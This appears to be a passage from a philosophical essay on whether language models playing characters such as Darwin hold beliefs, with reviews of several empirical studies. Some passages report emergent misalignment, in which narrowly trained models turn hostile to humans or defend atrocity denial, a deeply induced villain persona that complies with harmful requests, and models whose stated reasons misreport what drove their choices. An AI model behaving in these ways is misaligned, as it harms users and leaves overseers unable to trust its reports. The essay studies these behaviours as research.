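Another test is what Van Leeuwen calls cognitive governance, which means that factual beliefs fill the gaps in what we imagine, but not the other way around. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will probably go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Imagining this doesn't lead them to believe that the statue is under water.

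The remaining test is whether a person tends to lose the attitude when faced with contrary evidence, without choosing to give it up. For example, someone who believes that Germans still use the Deutschmark loses that belief when they arrive in Germany and see euros.

Van Leeuwen argues that much religious conviction fails these tests. Anthropologists reported that the Vezo of Madagascar believe in the ancestors when attending to tombs, dreams or illnesses, but treat death as total annihilation in other settings. In a study of people leaving cults, a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt in 71 percent of cases. Van Leeuwen calls the attitude "religious credence" and thinks it resembles imagining in several ways. His account only partly supports the view that belief and pretense are enough, because it adds another attitude.

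Van Leeuwen's critics deny that religious belief is a different attitude from factual belief. Szocik argues in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen* that the two differ only in content. Another objection is that devout Christians try to act on their faith all day and not just in church. Van Leeuwen, in *Working for Faith*, thinks this supports him, because living by faith is demanding and nobody has to work at acting on an ordinary factual belief. The reviewer of *Religion as Make-Believe* finds it plausible that some people have the attitude Van Leeuwen describes.

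Neil Levy's reply, in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017), is the most relevant to language models. He argues that many kinds of belief may depend on prompts, in the ordinary sense of things that bring them to mind. Van Leeuwen allows for lapses such as forgetting, but if lapses are common, we can infer little about the attitude behind a claim from a failure to act on it in some setting. Egan's friend with the computer, for example, failed to use a plain factual belief where it was relevant.

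Levy's point weakens the test of settings, but a reminder can still help distinguish belief from pretense. Once someone reminds Egan's friend that the computer needs electricity, the plan to check email looks silly. Reminding an actor of her lines after the show doesn't make her act on them. The reminder makes a belief available again, whereas an actor's pretense guides her only while she thinks she is performing.

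Governance may be the most useful of the tests for a model. While a model plays Darwin, its modern beliefs should fill in whatever the role leaves open, so a statue that falls overboard still sinks. The claim that the aether exists shouldn't fill gaps outside the role. If the model was later asked for a realistic story about a modern observatory and wrote astronomers who worry about the aether, that claim would be governing other attitudes, as a factual belief does.

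### Chatbots as role-players

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds first set out the role-play view of language models in full in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest treating a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character "believes" and "wants" without assuming that the system producing the dialogue has beliefs and wants like ours.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) corrects a common misreading of his earlier statement that language models don't literally have beliefs. He meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model produces, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. He wasn't claiming to have discovered the models' true nature.

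For Shanahan, the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system becomes able to do more. A bare network only assigns probabilities to the next word and does nothing until engineers build it into a larger system. A simple chatbot does behave in various ways, and it is natural to say that it "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. But it can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks "belief" has its original use in situations like this, where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say. Vision, web search and a body, real or virtual, would each bring a model closer to doing that.

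A model that can search the web could therefore give us better evidence than a simple chatbot. Suppose it looks up how light travels and reads that light needs no medium, but still says, while playing Darwin, that light travels through the aether. If it then uses what it read to answer a question out of character, it has treated the article as evidence and the claim about the aether as part of a performance. Role-play describes this behavior much better than fragmented belief does.

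### What a pretender has to keep track of

To pretend that a cardboard box is a boat, a child has to represent it as a boat while keeping track of the fact that it is a box. If she rows it because she has mistaken it for a boat, she isn't pretending. Similarly, a model can pretend that there is an aether only if something in it represents how light really travels and something marks the aether as part of the pretense.

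The usual evidence for the background belief is that the assistant says light needs no medium, but if the persona selection model is right, the assistant is only another character and may not be expressing what the "player" believed all along. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, illustrate the problem with two people, Roberta and Callum, who play a Ruthless Queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. We could predict the game by ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but it is simpler to ascribe them only to the two players. Keeling and Street reject the corresponding account of language models, in which a model with a mind plays a character without one. They think it is at least plausible that the characters themselves have beliefs, in which case Darwin's talk of the aether may not be anyone's pretense.

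How the model acquired the character affects whether it has any record that the claim is part of a performance. If the model was prompted to be Darwin, that instruction stays in the text the network is continuing and could serve as a record. Fine-tuning without a prompt leaves no such text. The network might still have learned to treat Darwin's answers as a performance, but we would need evidence for that. Such a record is least likely when a model has been fine-tuned on false facts, such as the one about Roman concrete. A model that repeats these claims is sincerely mistaken, if it can be sincere at all, so pretense is the wrong description.

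A model could be tested for something like the children's surprise at the bitten Playdough. A user playing a sailor on Darwin's ship might write that he has chest pains and a numb arm in real life. A competent performer would immediately stop playing Darwin and tell him to call an ambulance. If the model did this reliably, and ignored the same symptoms when only the sailor had them, it would be keeping track of the difference between the game and the user's real situation. This wouldn't show that it does the same for the aether, but it would remove one reason for thinking that it can't.

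### What each version predicts

| Follow-up | Fragmented belief | Acceptance | Pretense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question, in character | Aether if the wording opens the Victorian compartment | Aether while the task is the same | Aether, with occasional slips into modern physics |
| "Are you sure?" | Gives up the aether if modern physics becomes active too, but may return to it later | Admits that it is an assumption, unless instructed not to | Whatever Darwin would plausibly reply |
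| Task that depends on the claim | Uses the aether if the task opens the compartment, even in serious work | Uses it only in the task it was adopted for | Uses it only as part of the performance |
| Question outside the character | Depends on the wording | No medium needed | No medium needed |

Fragmented belief differs most from the others after the role-play has ended. An experimenter could end the game and repeat the request for help with a real vacuum chamber, this time in the language of a Victorian engineer. A model with a Victorian compartment might use the aether in its design, as the dog salivates on returning to the old room. A performer, or someone who had only accepted the aether for an earlier task, would use modern physics. The old-fashioned language might make a performer think the game had restarted, so the experimenter should also try an old-fashioned request unrelated to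 Darwin or light and see whether the model stays in the assistant's voice.

Acceptance and pretense are harder to tell apart, because the instruction never to mention the role hides the clearest difference between them. The experimenter could remove that instruction and ask whether the aether is real. A model working from a premise should readily say that it is assuming the aether exists for the task, while one giving a performance may well go on answering as Darwin.

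## Whether one state lies behind differently worded answers, and whose it is

Fragmented belief, acceptance, pretense, alief and bimagination all assume that something fairly definite lies behind a model's answers. But if a model playing Darwin affirms the aether under one wording and drops it under another, perhaps each wording produces its own answer and there is no state to classify. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such a state by checking whether a single number could account for a model's answers to sixteen questions about the same case.

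### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, the same three sets of 500 cases each. In the first set, each case is a patient from an American health survey, and the model judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease from details such as age, weight and medical history. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players have hidden roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges whether the average result was higher under condition A or condition B.

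Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely something is, for example how likely the patient is to have the disease. The model answers one with a number, one with a range, and one with a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". Another question asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision under a stated rule. There are four levels of caution, and each comes in three versions. At the 20 percent level, for example, the versions are:

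- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide on screening, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

Someone who cares only about the average result should answer all three the same way. For example, if the probability is exactly 20 percent, the bet gains 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 points on average, so accepting and declining are equally good.

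Smolin and Wilder then suppose that the model has a hidden degree of belief about each case, *z*, between 0 and 1. Apart from chance, *z* is all that the sixteen answers to that case have in common. This assumption alone would fit any sixteen answers, because the digits of one number could encode them. Smolin and Wilder therefore also require that a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to recommend screening.

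### From a degree of belief to a yes or no

For a yes-or-no question, the formula that links *z* to the probability *P* of a "yes" is

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β* log[*z* / (1 − *z*)].

Both sides use odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. Each question has its own *α* and *β*, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from the model's answers. A higher *α* means that the model says yes more readily to that question, and a higher *β* means that its answer depends more sharply on *z*. The formula is easier to use without the logarithms:

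*P* / (1 − *P*) = *e*^*α* × [*z* / (1 − *z*)]^*β*.

As an invented example, suppose that *β* is 2 and *e*^*α* is 16 for the question with the 20 percent rule. For a patient with *z* = 1/3, the odds of disease are 1/2, so the odds of a "yes" are 16 × (1/2)² = 4, and the model recommends screening 80 percent of the time. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, the odds of disease are 1/9, and the model recommends screening about 16 percent of the time. At *z* = 0.2 it is equally likely to say yes or no, so it follows the rule on average. With a much higher *β*, and *α* adjusted to keep the 50 percent point at 0.2, it would say yes to nearly everyone above 0.2 and no to nearly everyone below.

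Suppose the same model is less inclined to accept bets, so that *e*^*α* is only 4 for the betting question. It is equally likely to accept or decline at *z* = 1/3. A patient with *z* = 0.25 falls between the two thresholds. The model recommends screening this patient 64 percent of the time but accepts the equivalent bet only 31 percent of the time. These answers conflict even though they come from the same degree of belief.

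Similarly, with Darwin, the model might need a higher degree of belief to say "there is certainly an aether" than to mention the aether in passing. In that case, it should also affirm under the easy wording any claim it affirms under the demanding one. If it affirmed some claims only under the demanding wording and others only under the easy one, a single degree of belief for each claim would explain little.

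### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula's values from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new patient, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model's actual answers differed and measured how often the predictions ordered the pair correctly, which guessing would do half the time (a score of 0.5).

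The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three sets, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Scores rose broadly with general ability, and weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, a stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the improvement over guessing achieved by all the other answers together.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula without one version of the rules, such as the bets, or without a whole subject, such as Werewolf. Predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got significantly worse for weaker ones. They also found that the strongest models' decisions contained very little information about who was really ill beyond what *z* captured.

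One of their checks bears on the mixed states that Gendler and Egan propose. They gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one and found that this barely improved the predictions. If one state had guided what the models said about likelihood and another their decisions, we would expect the second number to help. The strong models also behaved more like Ada, with her steady 60 percent, than like Tom, whose certainty changes with the setting.

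Weaker models changed their thresholds from one version of a rule to another, and they often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet could come from caution about risk. They suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but translate them into answers inconsistently.

### What a skeptic can still say

Smolin and Wilder allow that someone could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. Their result is that treating a strong model as having a degree of belief is useful, because it lets an observer predict what the model will do, including in kinds of decision the observer hasn't seen it make.

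A skeptic could add that all sixteen prompts include the patient's full profile and ask the model to reason before it answers. A spreadsheet that added up risk factors would give the same total each time and would also pass. The test shows that the answers depend on a common assessment, but it doesn't show that the model keeps this assessment without the profile or uses it to think about anything else. A defender can reply that the strong models apply the assessment to bets, costs and thresholds in three different subjects, which no spreadsheet for kidney disease could do.

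The results are also weaker evidence about Darwin than about an assistant estimating probabilities. None of the prompts assign a character or challenge an answer, and the questions differ mostly in the decision rule. They don't switch between Victorian and modern language, a change that might open a different compartment. An experimenter could adapt the method by replacing the patients with several hundred claims about nature, including some that only a Victorian would accept, and putting each claim to the model in sixteen wordings. If one number per claim predicted Darwin's answers, there would be something to classify under one of the rival accounts.

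### Models that misreport their reasons

Smolin and Wilder mention a 2025 paper, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, in which Arka Pal and colleagues argue that models' actions don't match their confidence. For example, a model might put the chance of an event at 60 percent but refuse a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder find that such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models.

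*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) looked at a different mismatch, between the reason a model gives for a choice and the reason that best explains it. In one task, the model sees two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug is better on all four. The model picks the one it expects to give patients the best outcome over five years and names the attribute that mattered most.

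Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, in order to find out what drove its choices. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the drugs on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and durability a weight of 0.8, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability. Efficacy contributes 1.5 and durability contributes 1.6, so durability is the main driver of this choice even though efficacy has the larger weight.

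These weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices in new problems about drugs, public policies and software. But the attribute the model named matched the one the weights identified only 61.0 percent of the time. The match rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it.

Some of the mismatches are close calls, like the choice between 1.5 and 1.6. The model named a different attribute 42 percent of the time when the top two contributions were most similar, but only 11 percent of the time when they were furthest apart. The weights are only an estimate of what drives the choices, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the attribute that the weights identified changed the model's choice in 59 percent of cases, while removing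 the one that the model had named changed it in 36 percent. The weights were therefore usually the better guide when the two disagreed.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable local priorities that the models can only partly put into words. They take their view of belief from Schwitzgebel.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model can have a steady view about which drug is better and still be wrong about why, just as Juliet can misjudge what affects her grading. The mismatch is a reason to distrust what a model says about itself, for instance when we ask whether it believes in the aether or is only playing a part. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the model has a view about light.

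The choices were not perfectly stable either. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four forms, changing the order of the attributes and which drug came first, and asked each form three times. Two answers to the same problem agreed about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices. A model can therefore have a definite overall tendency but still sometimes choose differently when the order of a list changes.

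### Network or conversation

If one state lies behind differently worded answers, its owner could be the network, which has the same weights in every conversation, or the network as it runs in a single conversation. Philosophers call the latter a "virtual instance" because a company may use several computers to keep one conversation going.

Smolin and Wilder compared these candidates by branching conversations. They asked a model to reason about each case five separate times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. They used 30 cases from each subject and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, for a total of 750 answers per model in each subject.

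If only the weights mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. One way to measure the effect of the reasoning is to compare the variance of the average answers with the variance of all the answers. Suppose a model answers 20 and 40 percent after one piece of reasoning, and 40 and 60 percent after another. The averages are 30 and 50 percent. With probabilities written as decimals, the variance of all four answers is 0.02 and the variance of the two averages is 0.01, so the reasoning explains half of the variation. In Smolin and Wilder's models, the reasoning typically explained around half too.

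They also used answers given after one piece of reasoning to predict answers given after another. These predictions had some success, but were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. So a model's view of a case seems to come partly from the network and partly from the particular conversation. For Darwin, this means that a fresh conversation is an imperfect way to find out what the model believed in the old one.

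The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a conversation has too little continuity to have a mind of its own, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that a network also stores intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on them for each new token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of these links can carry a plan. For example, a model writing a couplet may settle on "rabbit" as the rhyme before it starts the line. Beckmann and Butlin think this makes a single conversation a serious candidate for the owner of belief-like states.

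### The character as the owner

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) holds that we should ascribe beliefs to the character, even if it is unwise to ascribe them to the network. It compares the network to a novelist, who must track what each character believes. Readers can sensibly discuss those beliefs without thinking that the novelist shares them. On this view, we can likewise discuss the assistant's beliefs without ascribing them to the network. We can call a belief-like state that belongs to a character a "persona-level state".

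The comparison separates mistakes an author gives a character on purpose from mistakes the author makes out of ignorance. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, it could be either. Darwin's aether is presumably a mistake of the first kind. If Darwin gave the wrong year for his own voyage because the network had never learned the right one, the mistake would be of the second kind, and would be evidence about the network's knowledge rather than Darwin's beliefs.

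Marks and colleagues discuss an exchange in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The equation was correct according to the model's private reasoning, but the reply began by calling it incorrect, then immediately apologized and called it correct. Marks and colleagues suspect the network has learned both that the assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "no" to very simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Alief would also explain the first "no", as an automatic response to a familiar type of question. On that account, the character has two conflicting states, whereas their explanation requires only that the network had an inconsistent picture of the character.

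In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers uses a more cautious term, "quasi-belief", for a state that can explain some of what a belief would explain, without our having to say that it is a belief. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) use his term in this way in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* when they report what models "believe" about the world. "Quasi-belief" serves much the same purpose as the asterisk in Schwitzgebel's "belief*".

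Chalmers also contrasts playing a character with realizing one. We can illustrate the difference with an actor who plays a doctor. She may say the right things on stage, but if someone in the audience collapses, she calls for a doctor. A person who went through medical school to please her parents may also have started by playing a part, but if she now diagnoses and treats patients wherever she is, she has become a doctor. Similarly, a network might only play Darwin but realize the assistant, because the assistant's way of answering guides nearly everything the network does.

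### Deep personas and shallow roles

Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish personas from roles. They reserve "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that a model tends to fall into and that we can recognize across conversations. Their clearest example is the assistant. Another is an "evil" persona, which can appear after developers train a model on something as narrow as writing insecure code. Such a model may then express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code.

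They classify Darwin as a role, meaning a thinner set of dispositions on top of a persona. They cite an experiment with Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. When the assistant plays Voldemort, its own values keep operating under the role, and it still refuses harmful requests. A model in which Voldemort has been induced more deeply complies with them.

It is less clear whether the network has a single representation of what is true that all its characters share. Beckmann and Butlin report a finding by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that the internal direction separating true from false claims depends on the persona, so the same claim can register as true for one persona and false for another. But Beckmann and Butlin also read the work of Sturgeon and colleagues as showing that ordinary historical roles leave the network's representation of truth largely unchanged. Both findings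 could be right if only deep personas change which claims the network represents as true.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a one-sentence identity, such as "You are a philosopher", and used a questionnaire to ask them whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent had no detectable effect on its answers, and telling it that it was a tax accountant, honest or otherwise, changed them slightly. Answers to a longer survey about subjects such as authority and human nature changed more. This suggests that characters share a good deal of the network's outlook. But a philosopher has no particular reason to think the world less safe than an assistant does, so the result may not carry over to a character such as Darwin, who has a very good reason to accept the aether.

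Beckmann and Butlin think that a deep persona could own beliefs in either of two ways. There might be a separate mind for each stretch of conversation in which the persona is active. Or all those stretches might belong to one mind, so that a user who loses a conversation with a cherished character and later coaxes the character back is talking to the same mind again. Oddly, on the second option, if two users tell the character conflicting things about a recent event, a single mind may believe both at the same time in different conversations.

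They also tested how a persona persists within a conversation. They used one in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being, and altered some of the stored intermediate results from its earlier replies without changing the text. The model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was before the change, and as a language model all ten times afterwards. This is a small, preliminary experiment, but it means that the text of Darwin's earlier answers may not be the only thing that sustains the persona. An experimenter who wanted to know why the aether reappears could alter the stored results as well as delete the text.

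A state we would ascribe to the assistant can also shape text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between two requests. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many variants, the network before its assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This result concerns a preference rather than a belief.

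### How the owner changes the classification

The table below applies the three candidates to a simple case. A model playing Darwin says the aether exists, then denies it after the user ends the role-play.

| Owner of the state | While the model speaks as Darwin | When the assistant denies the aether |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It pretends, if it represents modern physics and keeps track of the performance | It says what it believes |
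| The conversation | It pretends, or the prompt has changed what it believes | It stops pretending, or changes its mind |
| The character | Darwin believes in the aether | A different character speaks, and nobody has changed their mind |

The first and last rows can both be true. The network may be pretending that a claim is true while Darwin believes it, just as a novelist can make up a sincere character. Whether the aether claim is a belief or a pretense then depends on whose attitude is meant, the network's or Darwin's.

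Pretense also requires a pretender. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the assistant. On one, the network has goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. On another, it is more like an operating system on which characters run, with no aims apart from theirs. A network of the second kind simulates Darwin without pretending to be him. An intermediate possibility is that one character plays another. This seems the most natural description of a prompted Darwin, and the assistant's refusals when playing Voldemort support it. The assistant would then be the pretender, and its own view of light would be the background belief that pretense requires.

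Bimagination, alief and in-between belief are more sensitive to this choice of subject than belief and pretense are, because each has to be the state of a single subject. If Darwin supplies the confident assertions about the aether and the assistant supplies the modern physics, neither of them bimagines anything. In alief, the automatic response has to conflict with a belief of the same subject. A believer in the aether and a disbeliever don't together make somebody who half believes in it. So unless we have independent reasons to treat the network or the conversation as a single subject, evidence for any of these states has to come from within one character, such as an assistant that denies the aether and then relies on it.

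Nobody has yet run the branching test with characters, but it would be a good way to look for such reasons. An experimenter could take several hundred claims about nature and infer a degree of belief in each from the model's answers as Darwin. She could then use those degrees of belief to predict the assistant's answers in the same conversation, and both Darwin's and the assistant's answers in a new one. If Darwin's answers in one conversation predicted his answers in another much better than they predicted the assistant's, the state would appear to belong to the character. If they predicted the assistant's answers well in the same conversation but badly in a new one, the state would appear to belong to the conversation.

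### Judging honesty when answers vary

To lie is to say what one believes to be false, so a test of lying has to establish what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder give the example of MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, which rests on the assumption that we can elicit a model's beliefs and judge its lies against them. This works only if the elicited belief is consistent. If a model answers no whenever someone plainly asks whether light needs a medium, an experimenter can compare that with its answer under pressure, but if it answers no three times and yes twice, there is no settled belief to compare with.

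Setting aside claims on which a model's beliefs are inconsistent is reasonable, but it removes the cases that in-between belief is meant to describe. It can also make two models hard to compare. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs about 90 of 100 claims and lies about 18 of them, while another has consistent beliefs about only 40 and lies about 4. The first lies about 20 percent of its scored claims and the second about 10 percent, but we know nothing about the second model's honesty on the other 60. An evaluator could report the number of unstable claims alongside the score. She could also use Smolin and Wilder's method to infer a degree of belief for every claim. If a model flatly asserted that the aether exists, that would look like a lie at an inferred degree of belief of 0.05, but more like overconfidence at 0.5.

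A model's consistent answers outside a character don't settle what is happening when it plays one. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda raised this difficulty in 2025 in work on detecting deception. When a model says something false in a new context, it may be playing a role, or the context may have changed what it believes. Researchers who want to train or test a deception detector have to label examples as honest or deceptive, and the Darwin transcript could reasonably be given either label, or neither. If the belief belongs to the character, a mismatch between Darwin's words and the assistant's belief doesn't show that Darwin is lying.

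A truth probe might not resolve this. If a network's representation of truth depends on the persona, a high score for the claim that the aether exists could mean that the model's belief has changed, or only that the network represents what is true for Darwin. An experimenter can do somewhat better by ending the role-play in a copy of the conversation. If the model still says in the assistant's ordinary voice that the aether exists, the conversation has probably changed more than the role the model was playing.

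## Whether claims made in character survive challenge and use

Someone who believes in the aether should keep that belief when a stranger merely voices doubt, and should use it when working out what a lamp can do. Sturgeon and colleagues tested characters played by language models on both points. They also used truth probes to see whether the characters' false claims had moved toward what the network represents as true. The results depend heavily on how the researchers produced the character.

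### Fifteen characters and what they would have accepted

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the central tests on a much smaller one, Qwen 3 8B. Ten of the fifteen characters were historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each character, another language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Four categories matter most here:

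| Category | True today? | Would the character accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No |

The aether statement is era-believed for Darwin, and germ theory is era-disbelieved for someone who lived before the 1850s. Era-believed and era-false statements are all false and cover similar topics, so if a model treats them differently, the character is probably the reason. Comparing era-believed with era-true statements instead tests the effect of truth, since the character would accept both but only the era-true ones are true.

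### From a prompt to deeper character training

Besides the Darwin prompt and light fine-tuning on 300 answers, the researchers produced characters in two other ways. In one, they placed up to 32 questions and answers before the conversation that gave biographical details in the first person without naming anyone. This worked well for famous people but failed completely for some obscure ones. With all 32 details, the model took on the right identity in 50.4 percent of its answers on average, compared with 100 percent for prompting and 98.4 percent for light fine-tuning.

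The other method, Open Character Training, instills the character more deeply. The researchers write a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview, and a second language model answers questions in line with it. They train the target model to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones. The target model then writes descriptions of itself as the character, and the researchers fine-tune it on those descriptions.

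They compared these characters with models trained on bad medical advice. These models were a case of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. After the training, 6 percent of the Llama version's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

### Challenging a claim and reasoning from it

Both behavioral tests adapt a framework that Stewart Slocum and colleagues designed for false facts trained into models. The experimenters write the model's first reply, which makes the claim. When the model plays Darwin, that reply might say that, in his view, a luminiferous aether carries light waves. In the challenge test, the user responds with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model then judges whether the next reply defends the claim, retracts it, hedges or makes no sense. In the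 reasoning test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, as our lamp question does, and the judge decides whether the reply fits the claim.

Llama 3.3 70B gave these results:

| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

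The probe shifts are all on the same scale, where known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1, but each measures something slightly different.

- For light fine-tuning, +0.05 is how far the era-believed statements rose. They ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Era-true statements stood at 0.86.
- For deeper training, +0.124 is how much more the era-believed statements rose than the era-false ones, measured at layer 30 of the network. The same comparison at layer 56 gives +0.201, and a figure close to zero for light fine-tuning. Layer 56 is probably the safer choice, because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30.
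- For emergent misalignment, +0.28 covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 56 and 82 percent in the same row cover 390 statements from thirteen categories, including ordinary facts.

We can therefore trust the order of the three shifts more than their relative sizes. The claims tested also differ, since nobody asked the misaligned model about the aether.

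The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between the lightly trained characters and the misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace character on 7,049 examples with the same recipe they used for misalignment. The character defended its claims 3.3 percent of the time and reasoned from them 25.8 percent of the time. A misaligned model with the same amount of training defended its claims 45.8 percent of the time and reasoned from them 90.8 percent of the time.

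### Retracting a claim without leaving the character

After light fine-tuning, the characters defended era-true claims 64.9 percent of the time, era-believed claims 14.2 percent and era-false claims 0.5 percent. The last figure makes sense because the experimenters had made Darwin say something he would have rejected, so taking it back is in character.

The low defense rate for era-believed claims is harder to interpret, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that the model often retracts them while still speaking as the character. Darwin might concede, in Victorian prose, that he spoke too confidently about the aether. This could be good acting, since the Darwin prompt describes a modest man who acknowledges uncertainty, and such a man might well give way on hearing that many experts disagree. A low defense rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped playing the character.

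But Darwin would have been just as modest about the era-true claims, and the model defends those more than four times as often. If its answers depended only on what Darwin would say, the two rates should be similar. The difference suggests that, even while the model stays in character, what the network represents as true affects how firmly the character speaks, although the character has no access to it. In Nichols and Stich's terms, the pretender's filter seems to let part of the modern view through.

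After light fine-tuning, a claim's truth affects how often it is defended much more than the role does. The defense rate differs by 50.7 points between true and false claims that the character would accept, but by only 13.7 points between false claims he would accept and false claims he would reject. The role matters far more after deeper training. Characters trained this way defended era-believed claims 62.3 percent of the time and era-false claims 13.5 percent of the time, a difference of almost 49 points.

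Because the experimenters wrote the first reply, the model might not have made some of these claims on its own, and it may abandon claims more readily when it didn't write them. That would lower the rates for every category, but it wouldn't explain why true claims survive so much more often.

### Where the accounts differ

The results for light fine-tuning fit several accounts. A mediocre pretender would speak fluently, back down when challenged and often forget to reason in character. A skilled one would reason as if the aether existed for as long as the role lasted, so the 34.5 percent figure is evidence against skilled pretense but not against pretense in general. In-between belief also fits these results, but it would fit almost any others too.

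Fragmented belief could explain the effect of the challenge. The words "many experts disagree" might bring modern physics to mind, and the claim about the aether would then lose its support. True claims would survive because the Victorian and modern compartments both contain them. But the model often retracts the claim in character. If the challenge had opened the modern compartment, we would expect other modern beliefs to appear too. Asking Darwin about DNA straight after he gives up the aether would test this. If he still knows nothing about DNA, he has dropped only the claim about the aether.

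Alief fits less well, because a character who asserts that the aether exists and defends that claim even occasionally isn't disowning it. The 34.5 percent is also higher than we'd expect from an association that supplies no premises. A defender of alief could reply that the claim is already in the conversation, so some answers may fit it only because the model is continuing the text. The account most clearly predicts that a corrected claim will come back when the old phrase does, but these conversations can't test that because each ends after a single follow-up.

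A percentage also doesn't show the distinction between Ada and Tom. Because Sturgeon and colleagues ran each exchange once, the 14.2 percent could mean that the characters hold about one claim in seven firmly, or that they hold every claim weakly. Some evidence suggests that the claims differ. The characters defended roughly 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below the average and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above it. The relationship remained when the researchers instead used how far training had moved each claim's score, so it isn't only that some claims sound more plausible.

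The results from deeper character training rule out more, because an alief can't plausibly explain a character that defends its claims selectively and reasons from them 70 percent of the time. These models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, so the era's outlook affects more than a few familiar phrases. But we would expect the same behavior whether the character believes its claims or the model is performing the role very well, and the only evidence that favors belief is a modest probe shift.

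Testing these models without the character's prompt would help decide between the two. The researchers always gave the prompt in the behavioral tests, so nobody knows whether the deeply trained Darwin would still reason from the aether when a user asked the assistant for help with a vacuum chamber. Whether the model has a bimagining also depends on this, because bimagination requires some of belief's effects to continue after the pretense ends. We should look for a bimagining in the more deeply trained models, but the current results don't contain one.

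Emergent misalignment looks least like role-play, since the training examples offered no character to imitate. The results across thirteen categories complicate the simplest reading, which is that the model came to believe terrible things. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain errors of fact such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". For errors like that one, the probe shift on Llama was only +0.01. The model argues for the claim and reasons from it, but the probe score gives no evidence that it has started to represent the claim as true.

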